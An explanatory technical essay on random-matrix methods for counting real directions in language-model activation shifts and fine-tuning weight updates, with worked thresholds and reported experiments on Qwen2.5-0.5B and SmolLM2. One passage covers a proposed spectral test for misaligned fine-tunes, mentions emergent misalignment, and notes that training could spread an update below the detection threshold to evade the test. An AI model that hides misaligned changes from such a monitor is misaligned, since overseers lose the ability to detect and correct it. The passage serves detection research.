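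The left side stays finite at the edge only because the noise eigenvalues thin out there. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices*, give a case where this fails. If the noise is a random rotation matrix, all of its singular values are exactly 1, so there is no threshold, and any added direction, however weak, moves the top singular value away from the rest. Ordinary noise can hide a weak direction because its own singular values are spread out.

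### Why the outlier is too large and its direction is off

Multiplying out the outlier's position, again with σ = 1, gives

$$(1+\theta) + \gamma\,\frac{1+\theta}{\theta}$$

The first term is the true variance along v. The second is a bias, which is always positive and is about γ for a strong spike. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, traces it to chance correlations between the signal and the noise. In any finite sample, the noise in each of the other m − 1 directions has a squared correlation of about 1/n with the signal. The top eigenvector tilts slightly towards all of these directions and picks up extra variance from each, for a total of about (m − 1)/n, which is nearly γ.

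The same tilt makes the estimated direction wrong. Let v̂ be the top eigenvector of S. Its squared overlap with v, meaning the squared cosine of the angle between them, tends to

$$\langle \hat v, v\rangle^2 \to \frac{1-\gamma/\theta^2}{1+\gamma/\theta} \quad \text{if } \theta > \sqrt{\gamma}, \qquad 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

For a strong spike, the sine of the angle between the top eigenvector and v is about √(γ/θ), so halving this error takes four times as many samples. Just above the threshold, the top eigenvalue separates from the bulk, but its eigenvector is still nearly orthogonal to v. Below the threshold, the top eigenvector is no better than a random guess. Physicists call this "retarded learning" because a learner starts to learn the direction only after the number of samples passes a critical value.

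(Readers who look up the overlap formula should be careful. The preprint of Bandeira and colleagues has γ/θ² in the denominator where the formula above has γ/θ, apparently a misprint. Nadler and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derive the version given here, and *A Guide for Sparse PCA* quotes an equivalent one from Johnstone and Lu.)

These are limits for infinitely large matrices. At finite sizes, Nadler finds no sharp transition at a fixed strength, but the top eigenvector can still jump suddenly from near v to a random direction. This happens when the noise grows enough that the eigenvalue from the signal falls below the largest one from noise.

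Johnstone and Paul call the width of the bulk "eigenvalue spreading", the inflated outlier "eigenvalue bias" and the tilted direction "eigenvector inconsistency". *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) repeats these names and calls eigenvector inconsistency perhaps the least recognised of the three. That's unfortunate for interpretability work, where people often want the direction more than the eigenvalue.

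### How much the largest noise eigenvalue varies

In a real matrix of pure noise, the largest eigenvalue lands near the edge but not exactly on it. A test therefore needs to know how far above the edge chance alone can take it. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1, the largest eigenvalue has the approximate centre μ and scale s:

$$\mu = \frac{(\sqrt{n-1}+\sqrt{m})^2}{n}, \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{n-1}+\sqrt{m}}{n}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)^{1/3}$$

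The quantity (λ₁ − μ)/s follows the Tracy–Widom law, a slightly lopsided bell curve with a mean of about −1.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.3. The quantity exceeds 0.98 only 5% of the time, so a cutoff of μ + 0.98s gives a 5% false-alarm rate.

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, μ is 4.00 and s is 0.0098. The largest noise eigenvalue varies by about 0.3% from one random matrix to the next, so a singular value even 1% above the noise edge is strong evidence against pure noise. The variation is this small because the eigenvalues of a random matrix repel one another, which limits how far the largest one can move. This variation shrinks as n^(−2/3), faster than the usual n^(−1/2) for averages. Baik and colleagues show that the variation of an outlier above the threshold shrinks as n^(−1/2).

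A spike just over the threshold is still hard to detect. The outlier's position as a function of θ has its minimum at θ = √γ, so the curve is flat there, and the gap between the outlier and the bulk grows only with the square of the spike's excess over the threshold. In the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a spike 10% above the threshold gives an expected eigenvalue of 4.009, almost exactly the 5% cutoff.

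Gupta treats the gap as proportional to the excess and concludes that the test can resolve an excess of order n^(−2/3), or about 0.4% for this matrix. If the gap is instead proportional to the square of the excess, the smallest resolvable excess is of order n^(−1/3), or about 6%.

### 200 prompts in 4,096 dimensions

For a matrix of M's shape, γ = 4,096/200 = 20.48. The upper edge is 30.5 in units of the noise variance, and the threshold is √20.48 = 4.53. The table shows what happens to a spike of strength 4 and, separately, one of strength 10 as the number of prompts grows. The cosines measure how well the top eigenvector matches the true direction.

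| Prompts | Upper edge | Eigenvalue, θ = 4 | Cosine, θ = 4 | Eigenvalue, θ = 10 | Cosine, θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30.5 | at the edge | 0 | 33.5 | 0.51 |
| 400 | 17.6 | 17.8 | 0.32 | 22.3 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 0.61 | 15.5 | 0.82 |
| 4,096 | 4.0 | 6.25 | 0.87 | 12.1 | 0.95 |

With θ = 4, the data has five times as much variance along v as along any direction at right angles to it, but this is not visible in the spectrum with 200 prompts. In principle, the spike becomes visible when √(4,096/n) drops below 4, which takes more than 256 prompts. In practice it takes rather more, because with 300 prompts the spike's expected eigenvalue is 22.07, only 0.03 above the noise edge of 22.04, while the largest noise eigenvalue has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

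The spike with θ = 10 is easier to detect at 200 prompts. The largest eigenvalue from noise alone would exceed 30.7 only 5% of the time, and the spike's expected eigenvalue is 33.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. But that eigenvalue is three times the true variance of 11, and the estimated direction is 59 degrees away from the true one. Removing the estimated direction from the activations would remove only about 26% of the signal's energy, so a weak effect on the model's behaviour wouldn't show that the true direction is unimportant.

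The prompt side of the same singular direction is much more reliable. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give separate overlaps for the two sides of a matrix, and here the cosine between the estimated and true patterns across prompts is about 0.85. So the researcher would know fairly well which prompts moved most along the hidden direction, despite having a poor estimate of the direction itself.

All of this applies when the direction is unknown. If a candidate for v is already available, for example from labelled data, the researcher can measure the variance along v directly. With θ = 4 and 200 prompts, this variance is about 5 ± 0.5, compared with 1 ± 0.1 for noise, so v is easy to distinguish from noise even though it was invisible in the spectrum.

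Knowing something about the form of the direction can also help. *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (Dumitriu, Flynn and Wang, 2026) distinguishes between detecting that a spike exists and recovering a vector that correlates with it. It also points to a large literature on methods that do better than the top eigenvalue when v has few nonzero entries. The threshold √γ applies to methods based on the largest eigenvalue, not to every possible method.

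### The threshold is not the edge of the bulk

The thresholds for sample and population eigenvalues are easy to confuse. A *sample* eigenvalue must exceed the upper edge σ²(1 + √γ)² to count as an outlier. The *population* eigenvalue behind it needs to exceed only σ²(1 + √γ), because the bias pushes the sample eigenvalue higher. With 200 prompts and σ = 1, the thresholds are 30.5 for the sample eigenvalue and 5.5 for the population eigenvalue.

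Some applied papers get this wrong. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025), which uses the spectra of activations to detect hallucinations, states that population eigenvalues must exceed the upper edge and incorrectly says this is equivalent to θ > σ²(1 + √γ). In the paper's notation θ includes the factor σ², so the correct condition is θ > σ²√γ. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) also gives the condition as θ > σ²(1 + √γ). The error probably has little effect on the results, because EigenTrack passes measured eigenvalues to a trained classifier, and Ettori's compression method correctly compares sample eigenvalues with the edge.

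The mistaken rule would lead someone planning an experiment to collect far more prompts than necessary. A spike with θ = 10 has a population eigenvalue of 11. Detecting it in 4,096 dimensions would take 764 prompts under the mistaken rule, but only 41 under the correct one.

In an m-by-n weight update, a planted direction reaches the threshold when its singular value is σ(mn)^(1/4). For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that is 64σ, while noise alone has singular values up to 128σ. A real direction can therefore reach the threshold with half the singular value of the strongest noise direction and 1/4,096 of the noise's total energy.

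### The same energy over more directions

So far the signal has had a single direction. Gupta asks what happens to a weight update when a fixed amount of signal energy is split among several directions.

Write ΔW as noise plus r real singular directions with strengths b₁, …, b_r. If the matrix has n rows and noise variance σ² per entry, direction i acts as a spike of strength

$$\theta_i = \frac{b_i^2}{n\sigma^2}$$

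The strengths add up to τ, which is the energy of the whole signal divided by nσ². Fixing τ fixes the signal's energy. If the r directions share it equally, each has strength τ/r, and each is visible only if τ/r > √γ. Rearranging gives

$$r < \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\gamma}}$$

For a square matrix with τ = 16, the limit is 16 directions. For the 11,008-by-4,096 shape, it is about 26 because γ is smaller. The next table shows one signal in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, with its energy fixed at 0.4% of the noise energy. The upper edge of the bulk is 4.

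| Real directions | Strength of each | Largest eigenvalue | Cosine with the true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 18.1 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.25 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 1.07 | 4.004 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.5 | at the edge | 0 |

(When several directions are equally strong, the spectrum can't tell them apart, so the cosine is with the subspace they span.)

The update changes the weights by the same amount in every row of the table. With one direction, the signal is unmistakable. With 15, it is detectable in principle but not in practice, given that s is 0.0098 for this matrix. With 32, a test based on the largest eigenvalue does not detect it.

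A signal is hardest to detect when its energy is split evenly across its directions. If its rank r is below τ/√γ, at least one direction must be above the threshold however the energy is divided, because the largest share can't be smaller than the average. At higher ranks, a signal can still be detected if enough of its energy is in one direction.

An update can therefore contain plenty of real but diffuse structure even if a spectral test finds no outliers. Under this model, Altaf's average of 22 directions per matrix for Qwen2.5-0.5B includes only the directions strong enough to stand out, and there may be any number of weaker ones. The formula needs care when the signal is very diffuse, because the underlying theorems assume that the number of spikes stays fixed as the matrix grows. They should work well for a few dozen directions out of 4,096, but a signal that occupied thousands would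 change the shape of the bulk, and looking only for outliers would be the wrong test.

Gupta wants to use this result to detect misaligned models from their weights, without any examples of bad behaviour. The method would compare two fine-tunes of the same base model whose updates have equal energy, one misaligned and one benign. If the misaligned update is concentrated in a few directions and the benign one is diffuse, only the misaligned one will have an outlier.

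The mathematics doesn't establish that premise, and Gupta presents it as an untested hypothesis. The evidence for it is that a rank-one LoRA update is enough to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly. One direction can therefore be enough, but full fine-tuning might use many more. This evidence also doesn't cover benign updates, which, according to Gupta, nobody has measured at matched energy. Altaf found directions above the noise in all the ordinary instruct models in that study, which is a reason to doubt the premise. If benign updates also produce outliers, finding one doesn't show that a model is misaligned.

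Testing the premise requires full fine-tuning of both models with the same recipe. LoRA is unsuitable because its update has a preset rank and no noise bulk for a spike to rise above. Even a positive result might not hold for a model trained to evade the test. Gupta notes that such training could spread the update over more directions until none crossed the threshold.

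## How can the number of real directions be estimated in practice?

Every formula for the noise edge contains the noise variance σ², which researchers have to estimate from a spectrum that may also contain signal. Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least the 1960s, often for psychologists who wanted to know how many abilities lie behind a set of test scores. Their methods differ mainly in how they estimate the noise level.

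A small test case makes the estimation methods easier to compare. In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, Gavish and Donoho (2013) simulate a 100-by-100 matrix of Gaussian noise with variance 1/100 per entry, and add two real directions with singular values 2.5 and 1.7. Noise alone produces singular values up to about 2, and a real direction with singular value x above 1 appears near x + 1/x. The two directions should therefore appear at about 2.90 and 2.29, and the correct count is two.

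### Parallel analysis

John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965. According to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017), Horn simulated independent data with the same variances as the real data and kept a component if its eigenvalue exceeded the average of its simulated counterparts. Later users raised the threshold to the 95th percentile of the simulated eigenvalues.

The popular version, which Buja and Eyuboglu published in 1992, shuffles the real data instead of simulating new data. Applied to an activation shift matrix M, it goes like this:

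1. Take one activation entry and shuffle its values among the prompts. Do the same for every other entry, with a fresh shuffle each time.
2. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix.
3. Repeat until there are 19 shuffled matrices.
4. Keep the first direction of M if its singular value is larger than all 19 shuffled ones. Then compare the second with the second, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

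If the real matrix is pure noise, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest first singular value among the 20 matrices, so the false-alarm rate is 5%.

Shuffling keeps every entry's values but destroys the correlations between entries that make up a shared direction. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that this method finds the large components when the data has many dimensions and each component involves more than a few of them. It can miss smaller components.

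If alignment moves every prompt's activations by the same vector, each entry of the activation shift has the same value for every prompt, and shuffling changes nothing. The method needs centred data, so a researcher should subtract the mean shift first and count it separately.

Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, independently flip the sign of each matrix entry with probability 1/2 instead of shuffling the entries. If the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, the flipped noise is as likely as the original, even when every entry has a different variance. If the cutoff is the largest singular value across T flipped matrices, the false-alarm rate is at most 1/(T + 1) for a matrix of any size.

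That guarantee is useful for data shaped like M. When Hong and colleagues tested methods on pure noise, with 60 samples of 5,000 dimensions, three of the rivals to parallel analysis detected a signal in all 100 runs. Parallel analysis did so in one run, whether it used shuffles or flips.

Flipping and shuffling share two weaknesses. They cannot destroy a signal that sits in a single entry of the matrix, because a large entry stays large when its sign changes or it moves to another row. They also turn the signal's energy into noise, so one very strong direction raises the cutoff for all the others. Dobriban and Owen call this shadowing and address it with deflation, which means subtracting the strong direction before looking for the next one. Subtracting a badly estimated direction adds more error than it removes, so their final version subtracts only directions strong enough for this to improve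 the estimate.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (Jha, 2026) shows the same effect in data with 12 factors, 2,000 samples and 200 features. Raising one factor's loading from 3 to 18 increases the top singular values of the shuffled data. Jha proposes replacing each value with its rank within its column before shuffling, which limits the influence of extreme values. The method then counts directions in the ranked matrix, where the sizes of the original shifts no longer matter.

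### Sequential Tracy–Widom tests

Kritchman and Nadler set the cutoff from theory instead of simulated noise. *Estimation of the Number of Spikes, Possibly Equal, in the High-Dimensional Case* (Passemier and Yao, 2011) describes their procedure. It compares each eigenvalue with the 5% Tracy–Widom cutoff, starting with the largest, and counts one spike for each that exceeds it, stopping at the first that doesn't. In the test case the 5% cutoff is a singular value of about 2.03, and both directions are well above it.

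The test assumes Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, and it requires an estimate of that variance. The simplest estimate, the average of the eigenvalues not yet counted as spikes, is too low because each spike's eigenvalue includes some of the noise. The error can be serious with few prompts. For example, with ten spikes of strength 10 in 4,096 dimensions and 200 prompts, the estimate would be about 5.5% too low, which would put the noise edge near 28.8 instead of 30.5 and cause the test to count noise as signal. Kritchman and Nadler use an estimate with a smaller bias.

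Passemier and Yao stop counting where the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues become small. Two equally strong spikes also have a small gap between them, which could stop the count too early. To avoid this, they rely on the gaps between noise eigenvalues shrinking faster than the gap between equal spikes as the sample grows, and in practice they wait for two small gaps in a row.

### The hard threshold and shrinkage

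Gavish and Donoho have a different goal, which is to recover the signal matrix with the smallest squared error. Keeping a direction brings in its signal, but also the error in its estimated singular vectors. For a square matrix on the scale of the test case, a direction of true strength x contributes this much error:

$$\text{if dropped: } x^2 \qquad\qquad \text{if kept: } 2 + \frac{3}{x^2}$$

Just above the detection threshold at x = 1, keeping the direction costs about 5 and dropping it costs about 1. The costs are equal at x = √3, and a direction of that strength appears at

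$$\sqrt{3} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 2.309$$

For an n-by-n matrix whose noise entries have standard deviation σ, the rule is to keep singular values above 2.309σ√n. If σ is unknown, the threshold is 2.858 times the median singular value. The two thresholds agree because the median singular value of a square noise matrix is about 0.808σ√n, and a few real directions hardly change the median.

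The constant depends on the matrix's shape. For an 11,008-by-4,096 matrix, the threshold is about 1.87σ√11,008 and the noise edge is 1.61σ√11,008. The theory assumes a low-rank signal and independent noise entries with equal variance and a finite fourth moment.

The hard threshold undercounts the real directions by design. Those with strengths between 1 and √3 in the test case's units are detectable, but including them makes the reconstruction worse.

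Shrinkage avoids the choice between keeping a direction in full and dropping it. For a square matrix on the same scale, the best rule replaces an observed singular value y by

$$\sqrt{y^2 - 4}$$

and sets anything below 2 to zero. The test case's 2.90 becomes 2.10, and 2.29 becomes 1.11. Both are below the true strengths of 2.5 and 1.7 on purpose, because a direction estimated at the wrong angle should get less weight. In the worst case the squared error is 2 per direction, compared with 3 for the hard threshold and 5 for keeping exactly the true number of directions.

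The table gives the expected counts for the test case and two variations on it, with the noise variance known. The sign-flip cutoff is the 95th percentile.

| Method | Strengths 2.5 and 1.7, spread over all entries | Same strengths, each in a single entry | Spread out, with 2.5 raised to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracy–Widom test | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sign flips | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hard threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 |

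With a spread-out signal, the sign-flip cutoff, which is the edge of the flipped noise, is about 2.12, and both directions exceed it. When the strong direction has strength 8, the cutoff rises to about 2.58, and the weaker direction, at 2.29, falls below it.

The weaker direction's singular value is expected to fall only 0.02 below the hard threshold. It varies from one random matrix to the next with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the hard threshold would keep both directions in roughly four draws out of ten.

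### ScreeNOT

Donoho, Gavish and Romanov (2020), in *ScreeNOT*, also minimise the squared error, but allow for correlated noise. The user supplies the singular values, the shape of the matrix and a generous upper bound k on the number of real directions. ScreeNOT then works as follows:

1. Remove the k largest singular values, since any of them might be signal.
2. Put k artificial values in their place, which continue the remaining spectrum up to an edge.
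3. Treat the result as the spectrum of the noise, and solve one equation for the threshold at which keeping a direction starts to pay.

With white noise in a large square matrix, the equation again gives 4/√3. The ScreeNOT demonstration uses a 500-by-500 matrix with four real directions, of strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and sets the bound k to 12. Neighbouring noise entries in each column are correlated. An exhaustive search shows that keeping three directions gives the smallest error, and ScreeNOT's threshold also keeps three.

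So ScreeNOT also counts the directions worth keeping. Donoho and colleagues say in a footnote that parallel analysis may be preferable for counting statistically significant factors. ScreeNOT still depends on an assumption about the noise. The theory requires the noise spectrum to have an edge, and the artificial values in step 2 follow the way a bulk normally thins out there.

### What counts as noise?

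All these methods separate signal from noise, but it's not obvious what the noise is in a language model, because running the same prompt through the same two models twice gives the same activation shift, apart from rounding differences.

For M, noise is the part of each prompt's shift that is specific to that prompt, even if it is a real effect of alignment on that request. A direction counts as signal if it would appear again with a new set of prompts from the same source. This is an ordinary sampling problem, so the theory applies fairly directly if the prompts are independent.

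Prompts are often not independent. Suppose a researcher builds 200 prompts by wording each of 50 requests in four ways. If the four wordings produce nearly the same shift, the sample size is effectively 50. Pure noise in 4,096 dimensions would then have 50 large eigenvalues between about 65 and 101. The noise edge for 200 independent prompts is 30.5, so the researcher would report about 50 real directions when there are none.

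The same training steps produce every row of a weight update, so the rows are not independent samples, although Gupta's analysis treats them as samples. The whole update is one outcome of one training run, and the only way to tell which part of it is noise is to train again with a different random seed or a fresh sample of the data and see what changes.

A Gaussian matrix of the same shape is therefore a reference point for a weight update, but it doesn't model what training does by chance. Altaf calls it the least structured baseline possible and notes that even the difference between two unrelated trained checkpoints has more structure. Counts of directions stronger than Gaussian noise, such as the 22 per matrix in Qwen2.5-0.5B, don't measure how many of those directions a second run would produce.

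Scaling the Gaussian matrix to have the same energy as the update also causes shadowing. If ten directions hold half of an update's energy, the Gaussian matrix has twice the energy of the real noise, so its edge is √2 times too high.

There is a good reason to expect structured noise in an update. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes the error at the layer's output multiplied by the activation at its input. Even if the errors were random, the update would be largest along the directions where the activations are largest. A crude model of the noise is

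$$G^{1/2} Z A^{1/2}$$

where Z is a Gaussian matrix, A describes how the input activations vary together and G does the same for the errors. Strong directions in A would appear in the update whatever the training data taught.

### How the assumptions fail

Noise singular values spread over a wider range when the noise variance differs between samples. In an example from Hong and colleagues with 500 samples of 800 features, half the samples have noise variance 0.1 and half have 0.9. Shuffling mixes the two halves, so every entry has variance 0.5 and the largest singular value of the shuffled matrix is about 35.8. The noisier half alone has singular values up to about 41.8, so many noise directions are above the shuffled cutoff. In another of their examples, which has one real direction, the estimate was eleven with shuffling and one with sign flips.

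The shuffling method therefore works on M when variance differs between activation entries, but it can be unreliable when variance differs between prompts. Sign flips are safer if, for example, long prompts shift activations more erratically than short ones.

More uneven noise variances can make a signal easier to detect. *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model* (Ferreira and Metz, 2026) reports such cases for symmetric matrices whose noise variances are random. It also notes that sparse noise can produce a tail of very large eigenvalues, which can remove the gap between signal and noise. To estimate the number of signals, *Tracy-Widom distribution for heterogeneous Gram matrices with applications in signal detection* (Ding and Yang, 2020) provides a sequential test that allows the noise variances to be unknown and uneven.

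Heavy-tailed noise is a bigger problem because it removes the sharp upper edge of the noise's singular values. In a 4,096-by-4,096 noise matrix with standard deviation σ, a single entry larger than 64σ in magnitude is enough to act as a spike. Gaussian noise practically never produces an entry that large, but if the entries follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, there will be about 27 of them. Each can create a false direction, which is easy to recognise because its singular vectors are concentrated on one row and one column.

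Heavy-tailed entries affect the count differently depending on the method. With a cutoff from Gaussian theory, they create false spikes that inflate the count. Shuffling or sign-flipping the matrix keeps its extreme entries, which raises the cutoff and can hide real but weaker directions.

### A threshold for any bulk

If the noise spectrum is known, it doesn't have to look like Gaussian noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give the detection threshold for a general bulk. Take an n-by-m matrix with n ≤ m, let c = n/m, and let b be the upper edge of the noise singular values. Average over those singular values t to get

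$$\varphi(z) = \text{average of } \frac{z}{z^2 - t^2}, \qquad D(z) = \varphi(z)\left[c\,\varphi(z) + \frac{1-c}{z}\right]$$

A direction of strength θ produces an outlier if

$$\theta > \frac{1}{\sqrt{D(b)}}$$

with D evaluated just above the edge. The outlier appears at the value of z where D(z) = 1/θ². For the square white noise of the test case, φ is 1 at the edge, so the threshold is 1, as before.

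The theorem assumes that the noise spectrum ends at a finite edge, that the largest noise singular value converges to that edge, and that the signal points in a random direction relative to the noise. Heavy-tailed noise violates the first two assumptions. Training may well violate the third, if the signal and the noise are both concentrated in the directions where activations are large.

The threshold depends on the whole shape of the bulk, not only its edge. In *Spectrum Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) calculated thresholds for bulks with different distributions of population variances. The threshold was about 0.52 times the largest variance when all the variances were equal, and more than 2.2 times the largest when they followed a power law.

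Zhang and Wang then examined fifteen activation matrices from trained networks (the kind called A above). For each matrix, they used the average bulk eigenvalue to compute where the noise edge would be if the bulk had the standard shape. The second-largest eigenvalue was 5.3 to 73 times that edge. On simulated data with one planted spike, the same calculation matched the true edge to within 1%.

They conclude that a threshold that assumes the bulk's shape has no calibrated null on real network factors, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The large eigenvalues may be real structure in the data or part of a bulk with an unusual shape, and the threshold can't distinguish the two.

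The factors of 5.3 to 73 came from small image classifiers trained for differential privacy, so they may not hold for language models. The argument itself is more likely to apply, because the general-bulk formula needs the spectrum of the noise alone, and a single weight update doesn't provide one.

### Repeating the measurement

The alternative is to make fewer assumptions about the noise and check whether a direction comes back.

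For M, one can split the prompts at random into two halves, keeping rewordings of the same request together, then estimate the directions separately in each half and compare them. Even when a direction is real, the two estimates may agree only weakly. With a spike of strength 10, 4,096 dimensions and 100 prompts in each half, each estimate has a cosine of about 0.34 with the true direction, so the two estimates have a cosine of about 0.12 with each other. But two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so 0.12 is strong evidence that the direction is real.

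A variant estimates the direction in one half and measures the variance along it in the other. This works because the second half was not used to choose the direction. The expected variance here is 2.16, compared with 1 ± 0.14 for white noise.

Splitting the prompts in half makes weak directions harder to detect. The detection threshold rises from 4.53 with 200 prompts to 6.4 with 100, so a spike of strength 5 can be detectable in the full data but in neither half. A direction that fails to replicate may therefore be real but weak.

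For weight updates, the equivalent is a second training run with another seed and another sample of the data. Altaf takes the k strongest output directions of each update, with k = 16, puts them in the columns of U_A and U_B, and computes

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|U_A^{\top} U_B\|_F^2}{k}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the product. The overlap is 1 if the two runs use the same 16-dimensional subspace, and about k/m for random subspaces of an m-dimensional space. The random value is too generous a baseline, though, since even runs on unrelated data overlapped several times more than that.

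The overlap also ignores signs, so an update and its exact opposite have an overlap of 1 even though one undoes the other. The cosine between the two updates, each treated as one long list of numbers, keeps the sign and is worth reporting alongside the overlap.

Two runs can also supply the missing noise spectrum. Form the sum and the difference:

$$\frac{\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\Delta W_1 - \Delta W_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

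Any component the two runs share cancels in the difference and is √2 times as strong in the sum. If the run-specific parts are independent and symmetrically distributed, the sum and difference contain the same kind of noise, with the variances, correlations and tails that training produces. Directions in the sum that are stronger than any in the difference are candidates for signal. The runs should share as few training examples as possible, because noise from a shared example would look like signal.

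A direction that appears in every run may come from the optimiser, the length of the texts or any training at all, rather than from alignment. Ruling this out requires a matched control, which is the same base model fine-tuned with the same settings on data without alignment content. For preference training, Altaf's control keeps the prompts and answers but swaps the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. To compute M for the control, the researcher runs the same prompts through the control model and subtracts the same base activations.

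Altaf's Python files were longer than the instruction examples, so a single control couldn't match both the number of tokens and the number of training steps. The first control matched the tokens but had fewer than half as many steps. The second matched the steps, which took more than twice as many tokens.

### A checklist

1. Check that the two checkpoints belong together. The cosine between their weights should be close to 1 for an ordinary instruct model; it was at least 0.99 for the base and instruct pairs that Altaf measured. Count the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero, and discard directions weaker than simulated rounding error could produce.
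2. Decide what a repeat would be. For M it is a new set of prompts, and for ΔW a new training run.
3. Look for near-duplicate prompts, prompts or entries with unusual variances, and single extreme values. In M, subtract the mean shift and report it separately.
4. Choose the method by its purpose. To count real directions, use parallel analysis or a Tracy–Widom test. To reconstruct the signal, use shrinkage, the hard threshold or ScreeNOT.
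5. Compute the noise baseline: sign flips for M, and the difference between two runs for ΔW. If there is only one run, use a Gaussian matrix and call it a reference point.
6. Plant artificial directions of known strength in the noise baseline and find the weakest one that the method detects. A count of zero means little without this number.
7. Repeat the measurement on split halves or a second seed, and note which directions come back.
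8. Put a matched control through exactly the same steps. Attribute to alignment only what the control lacks.
9. Report the count for more than one cutoff, together with the weakest detectable strength from step 6.

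## Are alignment weight updates low-rank compared with noise?

Published descriptions of the rank of fine-tuning updates seem to contradict one another. In *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals* (2023), the singular values of updates to RoBERTa-Large fall off faster than those of a random matrix, so the updates look low-rank. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) describes full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics as high-rank, with updates whose rank is 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the updates from reinforcement learning and DPO "nearly full-rank".

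Mukherjee's group also found that these updates change only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. An update this sparse can still have full rank. For example, the 1,000-by-1,000 identity matrix has rank 1,000, although only 0.1% of its entries are nonzero.

Altaf traced much of the disagreement to the choice of measure and tested whether alignment data has a distinctive effect on an update's spectrum.

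### An instruction update against noise

Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and feed-forward weights of two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text:

- 10,000 instructions with answers, from a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset
- Wikipedia articles
- Python files
- the same Wikipedia articles with the words of each one in scrambled order

Every run used the same optimiser settings and three passes over the data. Each pass covered about 1.7 million tokens for Qwen and 1.9 million for SmolLM2. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives each measure as a fraction of the highest possible rank, averaged over Qwen's 168 matrices.

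| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Threshold count (1%) | Entropy rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction update | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 |

The instruction update's effective dimensionality is 2% below that of noise when measured by counting singular values above 1% of the largest. Raising that threshold to 10% widens the gap to 18%. The gap is 78% by stable rank, and 12%, 24% and 49% by the other measures.

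The update's spectrum has a few strong directions and a long tail that holds most of the energy. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise. In a matrix with 896 possible directions, an energy rank of 0.541 means about 485 directions, which is 30 times a LoRA rank of 16. So the papers that call full fine-tuning high-rank are right about the number of directions needed to reproduce an update, even though the update is far more concentrated than noise.

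Stable rank varies widely around this average, depending on the type of matrix. In Qwen's query matrices, the instruction update has a stable rank of 0.032, about an eighth of the noise value. In the value matrices, it is 0.251, nearly half the noise value for those matrices.

Noise is a weak baseline because trained weights already have structure. On average, the updates also have a lower stable rank than the pretrained weights, by about half on Qwen and by 75% to 86% on SmolLM2. One exception is Qwen's down projections (the last matrix in each feed-forward block), where the instruction update and the pretrained weights have nearly the same stable rank.

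According to Altaf, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* also compared the spectrum with noise and concluded that nothing about it was unusual. That comparison used the whole fine-tuned matrix, which looked like the pretrained matrix plus a little Gaussian noise. Weyl's inequality implies that the update's own strong directions barely show up in this comparison.

None of this applies to LoRA adapters, whose rank is set in advance. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also finds that matrices tuned with LoRA contain "intruder dimensions", strong new singular directions that full fine-tuning does not produce. A low stable rank in an adapter is therefore poor evidence about the update that full fine-tuning would have made.

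### Wikipedia, code and scrambled text

An instruction update could be concentrated because of what instructions teach, or because fine-tuning always gives concentrated updates. The controls separate these explanations.

| Training data | Stable rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank, SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python, same number of tokens | 0.094 | 0.034 |
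| Python, same number of steps | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

On Qwen, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and token-matched code differ by less than 0.005, and the confidence intervals for the differences include zero. On SmolLM2 the data does matter, because the gaps between the rows are far larger than the change from a second run with a new seed and new data, which is at most 0.0003. But instructions fall between Wikipedia and code, so the stable rank alone isn't enough to identify the instruction-tuned model.

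The runs are matched except that the instruction runs computed the training loss only on the answers, while the other runs computed it on every token. I see no reason to think this mismatch would cancel a real difference, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

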